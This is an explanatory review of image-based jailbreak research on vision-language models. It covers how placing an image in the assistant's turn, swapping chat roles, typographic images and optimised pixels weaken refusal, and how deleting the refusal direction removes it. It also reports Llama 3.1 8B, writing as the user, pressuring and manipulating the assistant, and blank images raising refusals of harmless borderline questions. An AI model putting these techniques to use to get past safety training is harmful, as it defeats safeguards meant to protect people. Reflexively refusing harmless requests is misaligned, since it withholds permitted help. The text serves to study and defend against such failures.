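# Image-based jailbreaks of vision-language models: placement, formatting and transfer between models

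## How vision-language models read images and learn to refuse

A vision-language model takes images and text as input and answers in text. Examples include Google's Gemini, OpenAI's GPT-5 and Alibaba's Qwen-VL series. Their developers train them to refuse certain requests, such as requests for help making a weapon. A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to answer a request it would otherwise refuse. In an image-based jailbreak, an attacker does this by attaching an image, moving it to an unusual place in the input, writing the request into it, or adjusting its pixels until the model complies.

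Vision-language models can respond much less safely when the harmful part of a request is in an image instead of the text. In pilot tests reported in *Transfer Safety Awareness for Cross-Modal Safety Drift in Multimodal Large Language Models* (Xiao, Cui and colleagues, 2026), a model responded safely to 98.3% of requests when the harmful element was in the text and 53.3% when it was in the image. The explanation starts with how the model takes in images.

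### From pixels to an answer

Suppose someone uploads a 448-by-448-pixel photograph of a padlock to Qwen2.5-VL and types, "How do I open this without the key?" Alibaba has published Qwen2.5-VL's weights (the learned numbers that make up the model) for anyone to download.

The photograph first passes through the vision encoder, a neural network that turns pictures into vectors (lists of numbers). The encoder cuts the photograph into square patches. *Attention-guided Fine-tuning of Multimodal Large Language Models Improves Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) gives their width as 14 pixels for this model. That makes 32 rows of 32, or 1,024 patches, and the encoder computes a vector for each. The vectors then pass through the connector, a small network between the encoder and the language model. In Qwen2.5-VL, according to *Counting Circuits* (2026), the connector merges the vectors of four neighbouring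 patches into one, so 1,024 vectors become 256. These 256 vectors are the image tokens. They have the same length as the vectors for words and word fragments (text tokens), and the model puts them into the language model's context like any other token, as *A failure of Imagination* (2026) explains. The language model then processes the image tokens and the question together and writes its answer one token at a time.

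In *Harnessing Textual Refusal Directions for Multimodal Safety* (2026), D'Incà, Sebe and Mancini treat this chain of encoder, connector and language model as the general form, but the parts differ between models. Gemma 3, an open-weight family from Google, processes images at 896 by 896 pixels, which gives 4,096 patches before any condensing. In Qwen3-VL, the successor of Qwen2.5-VL, features from three depths of the encoder also go directly into the first three layers of the language model, according to the *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025). Alibaba trained the newer Qwen3.5 on interleaved text, images and video from the start, according to *Ovis-Embedding* (2026). Much of the older jailbreak research used LLaVA-1.5, an early open model that connects an existing image encoder to an existing language model, and those findings may not hold for the newer designs.

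Text tokens come from a fixed vocabulary, so an attacker can change one only by swapping it for another. Pixels, and the image tokens computed from them, can change in tiny steps. Attackers use this to produce optimised images, adjusting the pixels slightly many times over.

The language model receives the question and the image tokens inside a chat template, a fixed format that marks whose turn it is and where an image sits. Software fills in this template automatically, so most users never learn that it exists. *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (Peláez-González, Herrera-Poyatos and colleagues, 2025) points out that the model receives considerably more tokens than the user sees on screen. The input usually includes a system prompt, a hidden instruction from the developer about how to behave, followed by the turns of the conversation with special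 tokens between them. In Microsoft's Phi-3.5-vision, the template contains, in order, a marker that opens the user's turn, the image, the question, a marker that closes the turn, and a marker that opens the assistant's turn. Everything the model writes comes after that last marker.

### How developers train refusal

Developers first pre-train a language model to predict the next token across a vast body of text. The resulting model can continue almost any text, including dangerous text. Developers then fine-tune it on examples of good answers. Next, people, or models standing in for them, rank alternative responses, and training on these rankings makes the preferred responses more likely. For harmful requests, the preferred response is a refusal. Training adjusts the model's weights until it refuses the kinds of harmful input found in the training data, without giving it a list of forbidden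 acts. Developers hope that it will also refuse harmful inputs the data did not contain.

That hope is often justified for text. Images are harder, partly because unsafe image-and-text data takes much more work to collect than unsafe text. D'Incà and colleagues write that vision-language models therefore typically inherit their safety from the language model inside them, with little dedicated safety training on images.

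The visual training added to the language model has other aims. For Qwen3-VL, Alibaba first trained only the connector, on about 67 billion tokens of captions, visual knowledge and text recognition, then trained the whole model on roughly a trillion tokens of mixed data. Training on that scale can disrupt what the language model learned earlier. *Safety Fine-Tuning at (Almost) No Cost* (2024) found that vision-language models gave harmful answers more often than the language models they came from, even to plain instructions, and concluded that visual fine-tuning had made them forget their safety training. A classifier also flagged 247 samples in LLaVA's training data as unsafe.

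Forgetting is probably only part of the explanation. Zou, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding and Rectifying Safety Perception Distortion in VLMs*, cite several studies in which the language model inside a vision-language model had lost little of its safety when tested on text alone. If so, the model still has its refusal behaviour, but the picture somehow fails to trigger it.

Peláez-González and colleagues call this kind of failure mismatched generalisation. Pre-training covers far more than safety training does, and when a request falls outside safety training, the model answers it competently instead of refusing. Requests that depend on a picture fit this description well, because the model learned to recognise a padlock or a weapon from billions of captioned images but learned to refuse mainly from text.

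Even when safety training includes images, it can tie refusal to the wrong features. Shayegani, Shahariar and colleagues (2025), in *Misaligned Roles, Misplaced Images*, argue that developers train refusal on one fixed input structure, with the image always in its standard place, and they report that moving the image made harmful answers more likely. *Safety Mirage* (2025) describes a version of LLaVA-1.5 that had been safety fine-tuned on images and refused an unsafe query. Replacing the query's first word with another harmless word was enough to get an answer, so the fine-tuning had evidently tied refusal to how a question begins.

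The form of the answer can also affect whether a model refuses. Gatys and Palaskar (2026), in *Visual Grounding Safety in Vision-Language Models*, built 15,401 pairs of harmful requests that differed only in whether the model should reply in words or by marking a point or box on the image. Averaged across five models, the refusal rate was 31 to 59 percentage points lower for marking, depending on the subject area. The harmful purpose was the same within each pair, so the difference must come from the output format.

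### The refusal direction

Researchers can look for the trigger inside the model. At every layer, a language model holds a vector of activations for each token, typically a few thousand numbers long. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, ran chat models on harmful instructions and on harmless ones, recorded the activations at the template tokens that follow the instruction, and subtracted one average from the other:

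$$r = \mu_{\text{harmful}} - \mu_{\text{harmless}}$$

Here μ is the mean activation vector over a set of requests at one layer and token position, and r is the refusal direction. The team computed a candidate direction for each layer and position and kept the one that best controlled refusal on separate test instructions.

Two dimensions are enough to show the arithmetic. Let two harmful requests produce the activations (4, 7) and (6, 5), and two harmless ones (1, 3) and (3, 1). The means are (5, 6) and (2, 2), so r = (3, 4). Its length is 5, and dividing by the length gives the unit vector (0.6, 0.8). To find how far any request lies along this direction, multiply its coordinates by 0.6 and 0.8 and add. The harmful mean scores 7.8, the harmless mean 2.8, and the midpoint between them is 5.3. The harmful request at (4, 7) scores 8.0, well on the refusing side. Now imagine that attaching a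 picture moves this request to (5, 2). The score falls to 4.6, on the harmless side, though the words have not changed. (Real models have no sharp threshold at the midpoint, only a tendency to refuse that rises along the axis.)

Arditi and colleagues showed by intervening on the direction that it affects refusal rather than only correlating with it. In 13 open chat models with up to 72 billion parameters, removing the component along r from the activations largely stopped the models from refusing harmful instructions. Adding r made them refuse harmless ones, including a request for the health benefits of yoga.

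Xiao and colleagues found that harmful wording moved Qwen3-VL-8B and Gemma-3-12B towards refusal much more than a harmful image did. They compared pairs of inputs with the same unsafe image and the same intent, one with openly harmful wording and one with innocent wording. In both models, the two versions were close together in general meaning but far apart along the refusal axis. Zou and colleagues found something similar in two older models, LLaVA-1.5 and MiniGPT-4. They trained a simple classifier to tell safe requests from unsafe ones using activations from text-only requests. When they gave it activations from requests with images, it labelled about 70% of the unsafe ones as safe.

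D'Incà and colleagues got a seemingly opposite result with Gemma 3, in which safe and unsafe images alike projected strongly onto the refusal direction. Qwen3-VL and InternVL 3.5 (an open Chinese model) also separated the two poorly. The results don't quite conflict, because the models differ, and Zou and colleagues compared each image with a caption of it, while D'Incà and colleagues asked the models to caption the images. But they do mean that an image's score is hard to interpret on its own, because part of it comes from the mere presence of an image. When D'Incà and colleagues subtracted the average activation for plain, randomly coloured images, the unsafe images moved towards the refusing side and the safe ones moved away from it.

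Treating refusal as a single direction is also a simplification for text. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) computed separate directions for 11 kinds of refusal and found them distinct. The directions for safety refusals were closer to one another than to those for refusals made because the model lacks an ability. *Question, Then Affirm* (2026) draws on earlier evidence that models can encode harmfulness separately from refusal, so a model may recognize a danger in a picture and still answer. Xiao and colleagues saw this when they read 200 failures of Qwen3-VL. In 63% of the responses, the model had engaged with the risky content without raising any concern, and in the other 37% it seemed to have overlooked it.

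### What an attacker controls

Users of a hosted service such as Gemini control little beyond the text and images they submit. The provider writes the system prompt, applies the chat template and, as Peláez-González and colleagues note, prevents users from inserting words into the model's side of the conversation. Providers may also run separate filters. *UniSAFE* (2026) distinguishes refusals by the system, which blocks a request or returns an error, from refusals that the model writes. Both look like a failed attack to an outsider, but only the model's own refusals provide evidence about its training.

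Anyone who downloads open weights controls the whole input, including the template and the position of the image. They can also compute the gradients needed to optimise an image. These show how a small change to each pixel would alter the probability of a given answer.

Someone who has a model's weights does not need an image to jailbreak it, because they can delete the refusal direction from the model. Image attacks on open models therefore matter in practice mainly when they also work on hosted models, or when an application built on an open model accepts images from strangers. Otherwise, they are useful for showing what refusal depends on.

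### How researchers count successes

The usual measure is the attack success rate, the share of harmful requests in a test that count as answered. The judge that decides which responses count can be crude. *Jailbreak susceptibility prediction and mitigation via the behavioral geometry of models* (2026) describes a typical phrase matcher, which counts a response as a jailbreak if it contains none of 30 stock refusal phrases, is at least ten characters long and is not an error message from the provider. The method is free and instant, which mattered for the roughly 215,000 responses in that study. However, it also counts nonsense as success and misses refusals in unusual words. The second error affects some models more than others. *Safety for Whom?* (2026) observes that open models such as Qwen2.5-Omni tend to refuse briefly in set phrases, whereas closed ones such as Meta's Muse Spark more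 often warn of the danger and suggest something safer. A phrase matcher could score such a warning as a jailbreak.

Judge models do better on this point. Some, such as Meta's Llama Guard, classify a response as safe or unsafe. The StrongREJECT judge, whose instructions *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) reprints, first checks whether the response is a refusal, then grades how convincing and how specific it is from 1 to 5, because a model can stop refusing and still produce nothing useful. *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks* (2024) found that earlier automated judges significantly overstated jailbreaks' success compared with human judges, and that jailbreaks that get past safety training tend to make the model less capable.

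Judges make errors in both directions, and at low success rates the false alarms dominate. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, give the expected result as

$$\text{measured rate} = \text{TPR}\cdot a + \text{FPR}\cdot(1-a)$$

where a is the true success rate, TPR the share of real successes that the judge catches and FPR the share of failures that it wrongly counts as successes. With a true rate of 10%, a judge that is right nine times in ten on both will report 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.9, or 18%. If it makes more mistakes on one model's style of answer than on another's, two equally safe models will seem to differ.

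The number of attempts changes the reported success rate even more. Under best-of-k scoring, an attack succeeds on a request if any of k attempts succeeds. *Jailbreaking Vision-Language Models Through the Visual Modality* (2026), for instance, uses best-of-five. If each attempt independently has a 10% chance of success, all five fail with probability 0.9⁵, or about 0.59, so best-of-five scoring raises the reported rate for the same attack from 10% to about 41%.

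Real attempts do not behave like this, because requests differ. A model may answer one request almost every time and refuse another almost always, so five tries at the same request tend to share a fate. Every row below has an average single-attempt rate of 10%:

| How the chance varies between requests | Best-of-five rate |
|---|---|
| 10% for every request | 41% |
| 20% for half of them, zero for the rest | 34% |
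| Spread smoothly, most requests near zero | 31% |
| 100% for one request in ten, zero for the rest | 10% |

The smooth case follows a model by Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*. They assume that the chances of success follow a Beta distribution, a flexible curve between 0 and 1 with two parameters, α and β. The expected rate after N attempts is then

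$$1-\prod_{j=0}^{N-1}\frac{\beta+j}{\alpha+\beta+j}$$

and the table uses α = 0.4 and β = 3.6. Attempts can be dependent for simpler reasons too. If the software always picks the most probable next token, repeating an identical input just repeats the answer.

An attack's single-attempt success rate does not determine its best-of-k rate, and the ranking of two attacks can change as k grows. Against GPT-4.1-mini, Feng and colleagues found that one attack trailed another on the first attempt but overtook it by the fifteenth. Chouldechova and colleagues examined a published comparison in which a new method scored 89% and an established one 31%, but the new method had 392 tries per request and the established one had a single try. In their own experiment, they sent unmodified harmful requests to Llama 2 7B, an older Meta model with a reputation for caution, 50 times each at a high randomness setting.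 For 83% of the requests, at least one response counted as harmful. A best-of-k figure for an image attack therefore needs to be compared with the result of trying the plain request k times.

### Transfer and universality

When someone makes an attack on one model and then tries it on another, the first is the source model and the second is the target model. Image transfer means that a finished image, or image and text pair, works on a model it was not made for. For example, a researcher might use LLaVA-1.5's gradients to adjust the pixels of a photograph, then upload the result to Gemini without further changes. If Gemini complies, the image has transferred. One reason to expect transfer to be difficult is that different encoders turn the same pixels into different vectors.

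Technique transfer only requires that the same method work on another model when applied afresh. Shayegani and colleagues changed the image's position in the input of Qwen2-VL, LLaVA-1.5 and Phi-3.5-vision. Each model has its own chat template, so they could not reuse one input and had to make the change separately for each model. An attacker can succeed on every model this way without having a file that works on more than one.

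In typographic attacks such as FigStep, which *One Modality to Forget Them All* (2026) describes, the attacker writes the harmful request as text in the image. The image isn't optimised for a particular model, so if it works on several models, that shows the technique transfers. It is not evidence that images optimised for one model would also work on others.

A universal image works with many different harmful requests on the same model. Zou and colleagues cite an example by Niu and colleagues, who optimised one perturbation, a pattern of small pixel changes, to work with prompts that were not used to make it. The maker of such an image doesn't need a new one for each request, but the image may still fail on every other model.

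## Where the image sits in the prompt

Every chat template has a usual place for the image, which in Phi-3.5-vision is just before the question. In a paper posted in April 2025 and published at ICLR in 2026, Shayegani and colleagues tested the effect of moving the image elsewhere on three open models, Qwen2-VL-7B, LLaVA-1.5-7B and Phi-3.5-vision. The move made a large difference to refusals even though the words and pixels stayed the same, so refusal depended on more than what someone asked for. However, much of the difference may come from something other than position.

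### Four places for one image

The team compared four conditions: no image, the image in its default place, the image after the request and just before the assistant's turn, and the image at the start of the assistant's turn, after the marker that prompts the model to answer. They ran each condition with the normal roles and again with the user and assistant markers swapped, for eight settings in total. The requests were 520 harmful instructions from a standard collection called AdvBench and 200 from another, HarmBench. Every request with an image used the same picture of firearms. The team scored the answers with a phrase matcher and, separately, with Llama Guard 3.

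These are the AdvBench success rates with the normal roles, in percent. Each cell gives the phrase matcher's figure and then Llama Guard's.

| Place of the image | LLaVA-1.5 | Phi-3.5-vision | Qwen2-VL |
|---|---|---|---|
| No image | 22.1 / 26.7 | 6.3 / 5.8 | 0.6 / 0.8 |
| Default place | 55.6 / 59.0 | 2.5 / 1.3 | 5.4 / 6.2 |
| End of the user's turn | 87.7 / 85.0 | 5.4 / 3.7 | 6.0 / 7.7 |
| Start of the assistant's turn | 91.2 / 66.7 | 68.7 / 51.0 | 37.3 / 31.7 |

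By the phrase matcher's count, Qwen2-VL answered 28 of the 520 requests with the image in its default place, 31 with it at the end of the user's turn and 194 with it at the start of the assistant's turn. The difference between 28 and 31 could easily be chance. Phi's counts for the same three places were 13, 28 and 357. LLaVA's were 289, 456 and 474, so most of its increase came with the move to the end of the user's turn. The start of the assistant's turn is the only place where all three models answered many more requests than with the image in its default place. Moving the image there from the default place also raised success rates on HarmBench, from 67.5% to 94% for LLaVA, from 4.5% to 75.5% for Phi and from 24.5% to 53% for Qwen2-VL.

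The default place is the right baseline for these comparisons because attaching an image has its own effect. *The Uncontrolled Variable* (2026) found that even an image unrelated to the request shifts a model's threshold for refusing. In Shayegani and colleagues' tests, the shift sometimes worked against the attacker. Phi answered 52 of the 200 HarmBench requests without an image but only 9 with the image in its default place.

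### Where the judges disagree

For LLaVA, which position looks most dangerous depends on the judge. With the image at the start of the assistant's turn, the phrase matcher counted 474 successes and Llama Guard counted 347, so at least 127 answers contained no stock refusal phrase but were classified as safe by Llama Guard. By Llama Guard's count, the attack success rate was highest, at 85%, with the image at the end of the user's turn. With the image at the start of the assistant's turn, the rate was only eight points higher than with the image in the default position.

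Shayegani and colleagues repeated the experiment with a picture of flowers. With the image in the last position, the phrase matcher again put LLaVA's attack success rate at 91%, but Llama Guard put it at 47%, slightly below its 52% for the default position. Attacks on Phi and Qwen2-VL still succeeded much more often under both judges. So the claim that an image in the assistant's turn weakens refusal in all three models depends, for LLaVA, on the phrase matcher, which counts any text without a refusal phrase as a successful attack.

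A likely explanation, inferred from the scores, is that LLaVA often wrote about the picture or strayed from the request when the picture was at the start of its own turn. The phrase matcher would count such text as a success. Llama Guard would rate most of it as safe, though it would presumably flag text about firearms more often than text about flowers, and the two pictures' scores do differ in that direction.

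The team concluded from the flower results that the content of the image hardly matters when the request is openly harmful. That fits the phrase matcher's figures, but not the 20-point gap in Llama Guard's figures for LLaVA. The gap is too large to be scoring noise, because the paper reports Llama Guard's AdvBench scores twice for the settings without an image, and the two sets differ by at most three points. In other models, the effect of image content varies. *Do VLMs Share Safety Neurons Across Modalities?* (2026) tested ten models on harmful text requests, and five of them refused more than 90% of the time whatever the image. Qwen2.5-VL-7B, however, refused 90.7% of the time with text alone and 76.9% with a harmful image. In about half of the requests where it switched from refusing to complying, it mentioned the image before complying.

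### Position or speaker

Moving the image to the start of the assistant's turn puts it in an unusual position and also changes who seems to have supplied it. Because the image follows the marker that opens that turn, the assistant appears to have received a harmful request and begun to answer it with a picture. Attackers who control the template have long done something similar with text, by writing the opening of a compliant answer and letting the model continue it.

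The role swaps help to separate these two explanations. With the markers exchanged, the request appears as something the assistant said, and the model continues as the user. Developers train the assistant to refuse and pay little attention to how the user behaves, so Shayegani and colleagues expected the model to be less careful in the user's role. The phrase matcher's AdvBench figures were, in percent:

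| Place of the image | LLaVA-1.5, normal → swapped | Phi-3.5-vision, normal → swapped | Qwen2-VL, normal → swapped |
|---|---|---|---|
| No image | 22.1 → 78.5 | 6.3 → 66.0 | 0.6 → 8.1 |
| Default place | 55.6 → 82.3 | 2.5 → 70.6 | 5.4 → 24.4 |
| End of the first turn | 87.7 → 93.5 | 5.4 → 77.1 | 6.0 → 32.9 |
| Start of the turn the model writes | 91.2 → 97.1 | 68.7 → 80.0 | 37.3 → 42.5 |

Phi's results suggest that whose turn the image falls in matters more than whether its position is unfamiliar. In Phi's template, the "end" setting places the image after the marker that closes the user's turn and directly before the marker that opens the assistant's. Phi's developers had not trained it on that layout either, yet the jailbreak success rate stayed at 5%. Moving the image just past the assistant's marker raised the rate to 69%, close to the 66% achieved by swapping the roles without an image.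 If an unfamiliar position were enough to break refusal, the rate should have been higher with the image just before the marker.

Position does seem to matter for LLaVA, which got much worse, according to both judges, when the image was moved after the request and the roles stayed the same. Qwen2-VL fits neither account neatly. Swapping the roles without an image gave 8% and moving the image to the end gave 6%, but the two changes together gave 33%, not far from the 37% for an image in the assistant's turn.

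A third possibility, which the eight settings cannot rule out, is that the refusal signal weakens when many tokens separate it from the answer. An image placed after the assistant's marker puts image tokens, often hundreds, between that marker and the first word of the answer. Arditi and colleagues measured refusal at the template tokens that follow the instruction, and in the normal layout the model starts writing right after them. A useful control would put harmless text of the same length in the same spot. If the jailbreak success rate rose just as much, the increase would not depend on using an image.

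Role swapping also makes the phrase matcher less reliable. The matcher looks for phrases an assistant would use to refuse, such as "I cannot assist". A model writing as the user might instead thank the assistant or ask a follow-up question, which the matcher would count as a jailbreak. For LLaVA with swapped roles and the image at the end, the success rate was 93% by the phrase matcher and 47% by Llama Guard. Moving the image without swapping the roles scored 85% with Llama Guard, so by that measure adding the role swap made the attack much weaker. On HarmBench, swapping the roles without an image lowered even the phrase-matching score for Qwen2-VL, from 17.5% to 7%. The paper's claim that combined changes consistently raise success holds mainly for the phrase matcher on AdvBench.

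### How far a request moves

Shayegani and colleagues also compared each attack's effect on the models' activations with the refusal direction r. For each attack, they took the requests on which it succeeded, recorded the activations at the last input token with and without the attack, and averaged the differences. This average, the attack vector a, describes how the attack shifts the activations of a typical request. They compared a with −r, which points from harmful requests towards harmless ones.

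The usual comparison is cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point the same way, whatever their lengths. It was high for all the attacks, but it did not explain why combined attacks did better, since it sometimes fell slightly when the team added a second change. So they computed a projection coefficient as well:

$$c = \frac{a\cdot(-r)}{\lVert r\rVert^{2}}$$

The coefficient c is how far the attack moves a request along the axis, as a fraction of the distance between the average harmful and average harmless requests, so c = 1 is the full distance.

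In the earlier example, r = (3, 4), so −r is (−3, −4). If one attack moves requests by (−1, −2), its cosine similarity with −r is 0.98 and its coefficient is 11/25, or 0.44. If a combined attack moves them by (−4, −2), the cosine similarity drops to 0.89 because the movement is less closely aligned with −r, but the coefficient rises to 20/25, or 0.80, so the combined attack moves requests nearly twice as far from refusal.

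In Qwen2-VL, the coefficient for swapped roles with the image at the end came close to 1 in the middle layers, above the coefficient for either change alone. The most convincing evidence for the measure, though, comes from text. The team combined role swapping with known text jailbreaks, including Evil Confidant and refusal suppression. On Qwen2-VL, the swap lowered average cosine similarity by 0.05 for both, but the success rate measured by the phrase matcher fell from 18% to 1% for Evil Confidant and rose from 7% to 77% for refusal suppression. The projection changed in the same direction as the success rate in both cases. The swap lowered it for Evil Confidant from layer 14 onwards, and raised it for refusal suppression, where it reached full strength in the middle layers.

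(Averaged over eight text jailbreaks and both judges, the preprint's figures for Qwen2-VL rise from 35.7% to about 54.5% with swapped roles. In their conference slides, Shayegani and colleagues give a rise from 35.7% to 84.1% for combinations with role-modality attacks, their name for the whole set of structural changes.)

The analysis is weak evidence of causation. The team computed each vector only from requests on which the attack had worked, and requests that the model answers will tend to look less like refused ones however the attack works. The input also ends in an image token when the image is at the start of the assistant's turn, whereas the team measured r at the end of a text prompt, so part of the movement may reflect the difference between image and text tokens. Arditi and colleagues tested causation by changing the activations and observing the model's behavior. A matching experiment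 here would add r back while the image is in the assistant's turn and check whether the refusals return.

### Training on every layout

If models learn to refuse in one layout, then training them on all the layouts should help, and it did. Shayegani and colleagues took about 5,000 harmful and 5,000 harmless instructions, used 80% of them for training, and put them into all eight settings. They paired the instructions with random images, harmful and harmless, so that the model could not use the picture as a cue. The training minimised

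$$\sum_{x\in H}\sum_{x'\in A(x)} L(x',\text{refusal}) \;+\; \sum_{x\in B}\sum_{x'\in A(x)} L(x',\text{normal answer})$$

where H is the set of harmful instructions, B the set of harmless ones, A(x) the eight versions of an instruction x, and L a loss that is small when the model finds the desired response probable. The team made a single pass over the data and adjusted only the language model, through small add-on matrices, leaving the vision encoder and connector as they were.

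After training, average attack success on AdvBench fell from 21% to 0 for Qwen2-VL, from 75% to 2.6% for LLaVA and from 47% to 2.3% for Phi. On HarmBench it fell from 32% to 0 for Qwen2-VL, from 74% to 5.9% for LLaVA and from 50% to 5.4% for Phi. These averages cover both judges and the seven settings other than the plain text request. The two judges' results still differed after training. On AdvBench, LLaVA's average was 0.3% with the phrase matcher and 4.9% with Llama Guard.

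It is less clear how much of this improvement comes from varying the layout. LLaVA's success rate on plain text requests, with no image and normal roles, fell from 22% to 0 on the phrase matcher's count, so the training also taught it to refuse in general. The main results do not include a model trained on the same refusals in the default layout alone, which would show what the other seven layouts add. The tests used the same eight layouts as the training, so they provide little evidence about other layouts.

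Refusals of harmless instructions fell in 12 of the 24 combinations of model and setting and rose in the other 12, although the team reports that they mostly fell and describes the drawback as small. Qwen2-VL improved in seven of its eight settings, LLaVA got worse in all eight, and Phi was mixed. For ordinary text requests, the refusal rate rose from 1.9% to 5.0% in LLaVA and from 1.9% to 6.0% in Phi. These rates are still low, but they are about three times what they were. Everyday instructions give a model little reason for caution, so questions that merely sound dangerous would be a harder test.

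On a standard test of questions about images, accuracy barely changed for Qwen2-VL, fell from 67.9% to 63.1% for LLaVA and rose from 62.9% to 71.9% for Phi. The training contained no such questions, so Phi's nine-point gain suggests that the score depends partly on things like the form of the answer.

### Who can move an image

Users of a hosted service cannot put an image in the assistant's turn, as Shayegani and colleagues acknowledge, and anyone running an open model can remove its refusals more directly. The results are therefore better evidence of what safety training teaches a model than of a threat to hosted services.

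The main experiments also cover only three small models, all several generations old by late 2026, and results vary widely among them. A published summary of the ICLR version by Shayegani and colleagues mentions additional tests on Qwen2.5, InternVL3.5 and Gemma 3 models with 2 to 72 billion parameters, but gives no figures. These tests don't show how a current closed model would respond.

The weakness of the user's role can cause problems even without an attacker. Some developers produce training conversations by having a model write both sides. The team first noticed the problem while doing this with Llama 3.1 8B. They supplied an opening question about cheating on taxes, and the model refused in the assistant's role, then, in the user's role, began to pressure and manipulate the assistant. Such text can end up in the training data of later models unless someone filters it out.

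### Images from earlier in the conversation

Images can also reach a model through ordinary use, before the harmful request. Some systems let a model call a tool that marks up a photograph or locates objects in it, then returns a new image for the model to reason with. In *When Think-with-Image Meets Safety*, Tian, Hu and colleagues (2026) studied whether such an exchange changes how a model treats a later harmful request.

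Every test ended with the same question and image from MM-SafetyBench, a collection that pairs harmful questions with pictures containing written words or generated scenes. The team varied only what came before. In the tool condition, the model worked on a harmless visual puzzle, called a tool, received an image back, and then got the harmful question. In the text-only control, an earlier turn resembled the tool exchange but had no returned image, and it dealt with either a normal or a harmful topic. A judge model scored only the final answer. The attack success rates, in percent, were:

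| Model | Asked directly | After a normal text turn | After a harmful-topic text turn | After tool use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 34.2 | 33.2 | 36.1 | 22.3 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 42.6 | 38.1 | 39.6 | 28.2 |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 36.1 | 38.1 | 35.6 | 23.8 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 45.0 | 44.1 | 47.5 | 21.8 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 42.1 | 43.1 | 48.5 | 23.3 |
| Llama-4-Scout | 41.6 | 44.1 | 44.6 | 34.7 |
| Pixtral-Large | 54.0 | 51.0 | 46.5 | 39.1 |

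Tool use lowered the success rate in all seven models, by between a sixth and a half. Adding an earlier text turn mostly made little difference. The content of the image the tool returned also had little effect. In Qwen3-VL-235B's conversations, replacing that image with a harmless picture gave a success rate of 24.8%, compared with 26.2% for an unsafe-looking picture, 25.7% for a blank or noisy one and 36.1% for direct questions.

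An earlier image without a tool call did not have this effect. The success rate on Qwen3-VL-235B was 38.1% after a neutral generated image and 35.6% after a harmful one. On Emu3, which can generate images itself, Tian and colleagues found that the success rate rose from 72.4% to 79.2% after a neutral image and to 83.9% after a harmful one. They could not run the tool condition on Emu3. An earlier image can raise or lower the success rate, depending on the model and on how the image got into the conversation.

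Tian and colleagues attribute the protection to the process of calling a tool. They estimated a safety direction in Qwen3-VL-8B by subtracting the average activation for unsafe answers from the average for safe ones. At the best layer, this direction ranked a safe answer above an unsafe one 85% of the time when the model answered directly and 94% of the time after tool use. Adding the direction found in direct answering lowered the attack success rate for direct answers from 36.6% to 23.8%, about as much as tool use did. Subtracting it after tool use raised the rate from 24.8% to 31.7%. But adding the direction found after tool use to direct answering lowered the rate only from 36.6% to 34.5%, which fits poorly with the idea that tool use simply adds a fixed push towards safety.

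The behavioural result also needs some caution. The sample had 202 questions, so the whole effect for Qwen3-VL-235B amounts to 25 answers. Five runs of Qwen3-VL-8B after tool use, all with the same setup, gave unsafe-answer rates from 17.3% to 24.8%. Most of the gaps in the table are clearly larger than that spread, but the one for Llama-4-Scout is not. About a third of the questions concern legal, financial or medical advice or government decisions, where an "unsafe" answer may be merely incautious. The rate counts only unsafe answers, so a fall could mean that the models refused more often or that they answered more vaguely after working through a long puzzle. Asking harmless questions after the same tool exchange would help distinguish these explanations.

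### Image first or text first

Almost anyone can put the image before or after the request without changing the template, because many services accept a message as a series of text and image parts.

The order could matter because, in most language models, a token can draw only on the tokens before it. If the image comes first, it can influence how the model processes every word of the request. If the text comes first, the model processes the request as it would without an image, and the image can influence only what follows. Putting the text first might make refusal more likely, because the model has already registered a harmful request when it processes the image, or less likely, because the image tokens then separate the request from the answer.

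Wei, Liao and colleagues, in *Do Multimodal LLMs Understand Order?*, tested fourteen models on multiple-choice questions with images and found that their answers were sensitive to the order of the image and text and to the order of the choices. The study looked at accuracy and did not measure refusal.

A literature search found no controlled test of whether refusal differs when the image comes before or after the text in ordinary user messages. The closest evidence is from Shayegani and colleagues, who moved the image from its default position to the end of the user's turn. The phrase matcher's AdvBench rate rose by 32 points for LLaVA, 3 for Phi and less than 1 for Qwen2-VL. This comparison is an imperfect substitute because, for Phi, the image came after the marker that closes the user's turn, whereas in an ordinary text-first message it would come before that marker.

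## Attaching an image that has nothing to do with the request

To measure the effect of attaching an image by itself, researchers often add a blank one, such as a plain white rectangle, and leave the words of the request unchanged. If every request comes with the same file, the image can't carry information about any particular request. Any change in refusals must then come from attaching an image at all, or from incidental features of the file such as its size.

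An unrelated image can make a model answer more harmful requests or fewer. Shayegani and colleagues had already seen a hint of this when their firearms picture, in its default position, made LLaVA-1.5 answer more of them and Phi-3.5-vision fewer.

### Harmless questions that sound dangerous

*The Uncontrolled Variable* (September 2026) tested four hosted models and seven open ones. It sent each request once as text alone and once with a blank image, then compared the two answers. Both versions went out in the same batch because hosted models can answer the same input differently from run to run, even at the lowest randomness setting.

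The hosted models received three sets of 100 harmless requests. The neutral set contained everyday instructions. The borderline set came from OR-Bench, a collection of harmless questions that sound harmful, on subjects such as privacy, self-harm and violence. The third set, from JailbreakBench, contained harmless requests on the same topics as a matching list of harmful ones. These are the refusal rates in percent, without and then with the canvas:

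| Model | Neutral | Borderline | Matched topics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2 → 2 | 12 → 63 | 3 → 36 |
| GPT-4o mini | 2 → 2 | 12 → 46 | 4 → 19 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 1 → 14 | 11 → 34 | 11 → 45 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0 → 2 | 16 → 13 | 11 → 18 |

With the canvas, three of the models refused borderline questions far more often, while Gemini 2.5 Flash refused slightly less often, which could be chance. The canvas had almost no effect on neutral requests, except in Flash-Lite. It therefore mostly changed how these models treated borderline requests.

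The team first took its borderline set from the first 100 questions in OR-Bench, which concern only deception and harassment because the file is sorted by category. It corrected this by using 30 questions from each of ten categories. The increase in refusals was then 35 points instead of 23 for Flash-Lite, and slightly larger than before for Claude and GPT-4o mini, at 52 and 36 points. Of Claude's 300 responses, 158 changed from an answer to a refusal and one from a refusal to an answer.

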